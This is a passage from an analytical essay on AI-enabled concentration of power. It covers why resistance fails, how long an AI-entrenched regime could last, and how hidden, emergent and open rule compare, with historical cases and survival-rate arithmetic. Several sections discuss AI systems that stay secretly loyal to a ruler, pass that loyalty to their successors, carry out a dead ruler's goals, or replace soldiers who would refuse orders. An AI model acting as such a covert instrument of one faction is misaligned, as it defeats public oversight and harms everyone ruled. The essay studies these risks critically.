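Workers whose employers depend on them have won more. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won rules on AI, including one that stops studios from requiring writers to use it. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Their aim was to reinstate an executive, so this was not a check on his power, but it showed that the company could not do without them. Such a threat would carry much less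 weight at an AI company whose systems did its research.

Letters from employees don't always have lasting effects. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation. California law now protects some of these warnings.

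American politicians have fought over who may regulate AI. A budget bill included a proposal to discourage states from regulating it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had demanded in September that seven companies provide information about chatbots that act as companions. That inquiry focused more on harm to children and teenagers than on the companies' power.

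Surveys also show widespread distrust. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. These answers don't measure how many people would act on their distrust. Jedlička lists more committed forms of protest, including hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, but he admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

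These cases are evidence against any scenario in which power concentrates while nobody objects, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards. The campaigners in Tucson could appeal to an elected council, the writers could stop work that the studios needed, and the senators had votes that counted. An extreme concentration of power would have removed these means of resistance or made them ineffective. The present struggle may prevent that concentration, but we can't infer from it that people would struggle, or win, after it had happened.

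### Three ways resistance can fail

People may not notice that they have lost power. They may notice but fail to coordinate. Or they may coordinate and have no leverage, meaning nothing that the ruler needs from them or has to fear. Each failure calls for a different remedy:

| Failure | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Students in Beijing who did not know what censored news would have told them | Independent information and audits of AI systems |
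| Noticing but not coordinating | East Germans who disliked their government before the protests of 1989 | Anonymous surveys, and pledges that take effect only if enough people join |
| Coordinating without leverage | Belarusians who protested in 2020 | Work that the ruler can't replace, soldiers who may refuse orders, or help from abroad |

In Belarus, the official results of the August 2020 election gave President Alexander Lukashenko 80% of the vote. More than 100,000 people marched in Minsk on several Sundays, and workers at large state factories went on strike. The protesters knew what was wrong and acted together. But the strikes faded, the security forces stayed loyal, Russia backed Lukashenko, and he remained in power.

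An investigator who found a quiet population could start by giving some people accurate information about who held power and surveying them anonymously about it. If they objected only once they had the information, they had not noticed before. If many had objected all along but thought that few others did, they had failed to coordinate. A lack of leverage is harder to detect before anyone protests. The investigator would have to ask what the ruler would lose if everyone stopped cooperating.

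AI could make any of these failures more likely, but the lack of leverage would be the hardest to repair. Better information and loyal assistants could help people notice what had happened and act together, but a fully automated economy or army would still run without them. Gaventa's study of the Appalachian valley suggests that a lack of leverage can also lead to the other failures.

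## How long such an arrangement could last

People with no leverage might still outlive the order that rules them. Rulers die, their allies turn on them, foreign armies invade, economies fail and beliefs change, and some combination of these has ended most dictatorships. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines the worst of them, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived, or whether future rulers could learn from these failures and stay in power indefinitely.

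These regimes are a useful comparison, though a painless order would be very different. Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* that the regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to retain power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler without that ambition could do without most of the terror, but he would still face death, rivals and economic slumps.

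### Death and succession

Caplan thinks succession matters most. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he argues that revolutions bring ruthless fanatics to power, while the stable regimes that follow attract cautious opportunists. After two generations, the opportunists vastly outnumber the fanatics. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev was one of the opportunists. By the time Gorbachev realised his reforms endangered the Communist Party, only mass murder could have saved its rule, and he was too squeamish to order it.

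Choosing an heir carefully may not make such an arrangement last. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, supervised Prince Juan Carlos's education from boyhood and named him as successor in 1969. Franco died in 1975, and by June 1977 the new king had helped Spain hold free elections.

Rulers have also tried to live longer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions that Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan, spent millions on research into extending life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up such research. It might also make a long life unnecessary, because a ruler could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, instructed to pursue his goals after his death.

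Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. In steps, their argument is:

1. Computers can copy information exactly, so an institution could preserve a detailed description of its goals without loss.
2. AGI systems could apply these goals to new situations, as an heir would, but they would not have to age or die.
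3. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, it could defend itself against rebels and rivals.
4. It could therefore pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The argument concerns what would be technically feasible, not what is likely. Its first step is the most secure. Suppose an institution stores three copies of every part of its goals, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the institution always restores the version that at least two copies share, an error survives only when two copies fail together:

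3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003

That is three in a million, and more copies would reduce it further.

The meaning of a text can change even if its words are preserved. The American constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages under that clause in 1896, but used it to forbid segregated schools in 1954. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving the text along with the minds that understood the goals, so that an institution could restart one of those minds and ask whether it agreed with a new interpretation.

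Goals could also drift when new AI systems replace old ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that a secretly loyal system might pass its loyalty on to the next generation, but it would have to do so reliably. Suppose engineers replace the systems every two years, and each replacement has a 1% chance of changing the goals significantly. The original goals would have a 61% chance of lasting a century (50 replacements), but less than a 1% chance of lasting a millennium. A ruler could avoid this by never replacing the systems, but that would be safe only if no rival was building better ones.

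### Allies, citizens, rivals and slumps

A dictator's colleagues can remove him, as Nikita Khrushchev's did in 1964. Stead and Hobbs think that loyal AI systems could make this less likely. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize control in Moscow and reverse Gorbachev's reforms. They had tanks in the streets but gave up after three days, partly because some military units would not attack the Russian parliament. Automated units might have attacked. The coup's failure casts some doubt on Caplan's view that the Soviet leaders mainly lacked nerve, since the hardliners also needed soldiers who were willing to attack.

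AI removes this threat more completely for one ruler than for several. The executives of Apex AI and Paradox AI could rule without the army's goodwill but still fall out with one another. Whoever maintains the AI systems might also change whom those systems obey. Ordinary citizens would be a smaller threat once automation had removed their leverage.

Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis, Mussolini, imperial Japan's leaders and the Khmer Rouge. Rivals also threaten a dictatorship by example. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to freer countries to avoid falling behind, and that what these leaders see there demoralises them. AI could remove this dilemma if it kept the country's technology up to date without anyone having to go abroad. Caplan has a greater fear of a world government, because its future leaders would have no freer country to see.

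A self-reinforcing lead in AI could hold off rivals only if it grew faster than they could copy or steal the technology behind it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, partly because of Soviet spies. According to 80,000 Hours, rapid self-improvement in AI might never happen, or it might fizzle out and let slower developers catch up. Nuclear weapons would protect an aspiring world ruler from invasion, but they would protect his rivals too, so he would need a lead large enough to overcome their weapons.

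Economic failure has a less certain effect. On Econlib (2009), Caplan argued that Soviet communism "could have lasted forever" despite its economy, given strict internal security and nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this, but the Kim family kept control of North Korea through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A brutal regime can therefore survive a slump that might force one that doesn't oppress people to give up power or start frightening them.

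AI might make slumps rarer by making the economy more productive. But dependence on AI systems makes an accidental failure much more dangerous, even though it protects the arrangement from anyone who wants to switch them off. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph lines across Europe and North America. A similar storm today could damage the power grids that a fully automated state would rely on.

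An order can end even when its rulers are secure, because their values or those of their heirs may change. AI systems with fixed values could remove this risk, although a living ruler might still change his mind. He would then no longer control the systems unless he could alter them, in which case their values would not be fixed.

People who argue that lock-in is possible acknowledge that much of this is speculative. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion drew on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the events that could have extremely lasting effects. He thinks such events are fairly likely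 within our lifetimes, but is not confident.

### Why "persist" needs a number

A claim that an order could persist means little without a length of time. If the chance of collapse is *h* every year, the chance of lasting *T* years is

*S* = (1 − *h*)^*T*

Small differences in *h* matter enormously over long periods:

| Chance of collapse per year | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium |
|---|---|---|
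| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 2% at first, then falling by a fiftieth of itself each year | 42% | 37% |
| 1/50 in the first year, 1/51 in the second, 1/52 in the third, and so on | 33% | 5% |

Past totalitarian regimes give a rough starting estimate. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for about four, and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. The Kims have ruled North Korea for 78 years so far. Three of these four regimes collapsed in a combined 168 years of rule, or about 1.8% a year. At that rate, a regime would have about a one in six chance of lasting a century. Four regimes are too few for a reliable estimate, and the result depends on what counts as an ending. China's Communist Party has held power since 1949, for example, but Caplan counts Mao's totalitarianism as over.

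To cut the yearly risk of collapse far below 1%, a ruler would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse. Suppose the ruler's death, disloyal allies, foreign rivals, economic failure and changing values each add 0.2 percentage points. If AI eliminated four of them, the order would have an 82% chance of lasting a century but only a 14% chance of lasting a millennium. A ruler also can't prepare for dangers nobody has thought of. Each may be very unlikely in any given year, but some will probably occur over a thousand years.

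An order could still last if it became less likely to collapse as it aged, for example because its rulers learned from every crisis. The last two rows of the table both start with a 2% risk that falls every year. In the upper row, the risks for all future years add up to 1, so the order has about a 37% chance of never collapsing. In the bottom row, the risk falls so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit, so the order is certain to end eventually.

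People living under a calm order could learn something about its risk from its age, but not much. Suppose they initially thought that yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely. After a century without a collapse, they should put the probability of the lower risk at

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.37) ≈ 71%

A hundred quiet years would therefore be only modest evidence that the order could last a thousand.

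On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quoted his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are mostly guesswork, and neither covers an order that nobody feels is oppressive, since 80,000 Hours defines totalitarianism by the complete, enforced subservience of everyone to the state.

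### Whether invisibility helps

People can't organise against a ruler they don't know about, and foreign governments can't denounce or sanction one. Rebels who removed the president would leave the hidden ruler in power. If Caplan is right that successors lose their nerve for violence, this would matter less for a hidden ruler's heirs, because they would seldom need to hurt anyone.

But a ruler who hides behind old institutions has to keep them working, and opponents can use them. The Medici governed Florence from behind its republican offices for sixty years. In 1494 Piero de' Medici surrendered the city's fortresses to an invading French army without permission, so the government shut him out of its palace and the family fled. Even an office that has been weak for centuries can be dangerous to a ruler. The Tokugawa shoguns held real power in Japan from 1603 while the emperors had little,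 but in 1868 the shoguns' enemies overthrew them in the emperor's name.

A hidden ruler also can't give orders openly. He can nudge a council towards a merger over several months, but in an invasion or a blackout he might need officials to obey him within hours, and they would have no reason to obey a stranger. AI systems that secretly obeyed him would solve this problem only where they, rather than people, controlled the response. Secrecy would also make succession difficult, because if two of his children each claimed to be the heir, no court could decide between them without revealing what they were inheriting.

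Exposure can destroy such power quickly. In September 2000, Peruvian television showed a video of Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence chief, bribing a congressman to change parties. Fujimori announced new elections two days later, and by the end of November he had fled to Japan and lost office. Many Peruvians already thought Fujimori had cheated in that year's election, so the video was not the only cause. Leaks often fail, as the early warnings about the NSA did. But people who believed in their institutions may be angrier to find them a sham than people who never believed in them.

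Whether hiding helps therefore depends on the risks it removes and the risks it adds. Suppose an open ruler has a 0.5% chance of being overthrown each year. Hiding cuts this to 0.1% but brings a 1% chance of exposure, and half of all exposures bring the ruler down. The hidden ruler's yearly risk is then

0.1% + (1% × 0.5) = 0.6%

which is slightly worse than ruling openly. If the chance of exposure were 0.2%, his risk would be only 0.2%, and hiding would be well worth it.

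Emergent concentration could last for different reasons. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but serious risk that human-level AI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. That could happen without anybody planning to rule, so there would be no plot to expose. The death of any one owner would change little, because their heirs would inherit. Even if people removed all the owners, the competition that had produced the concentration might produce it again.

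Nobody may be able to repair such an arrangement if it breaks down. When the mortgage market, which nobody directed, collapsed in 2008, governments and central banks had to rescue the banks from outside. If governments had come to depend on a few AI companies whose owners had never learned to act together, nobody might be able to mount a similar rescue. The arrangement might also be easier to reform, because owners who never meant to rule might not have prepared to defend their position.

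An open but painless ruler has neither problem, though everyone knows whom to blame:

| | Hidden rule | Emergent concentration | Open but painless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do opponents have a target? | Not until someone exposes the ruler | The owners, but removing them may not be enough | Yes, always |
| Can anyone command in a crisis? | Only through AI systems or intermediaries | Only if the owners can act together | Yes |
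| What happens to old institutions? | The ruler needs them as cover | They survive but matter less | The ruler can rewrite or abolish them |
| What would exposure do? | It could end the rule | It would reveal no plot, but might prompt reform | Nothing, as people already know |
| Who succeeds? | A secret heir or an AI system | Whoever inherits or buys the companies | A public heir, who may change course |
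| Who can repair the order? | The ruler, if he can do so secretly | Possibly nobody | The ruler |

These forms can also turn into one another. Caplan worries that weak hereditary dictators will become figureheads for whoever wins the contest to "advise" them. If the adviser were an AI system, a well-known and well-liked monarch could become a figurehead for the company that ran the system.

A hidden ruler is instead tempted to rule openly. With a 1% yearly chance of exposure, he would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years but only a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century. Secrecy is therefore most useful while the public can still threaten him. Once his machines controlled the army and the economy, he could survive exposure and might see little reason to keep the old institutions. The Medici ruled Florence from behind republican offices for sixty years, but they gave up the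 pretence after Emperor Charles V's troops restored them in 1530. Alessandro de' Medici became duke in 1532, and his relatives ruled openly until 1737, when the last of the line died without an heir. Open rule lasted more than three times as long as hidden rule, though foreign support at the start makes the comparison uneven. If a ruler behind AI systems did the same, his power would persist but would be hidden only at first.
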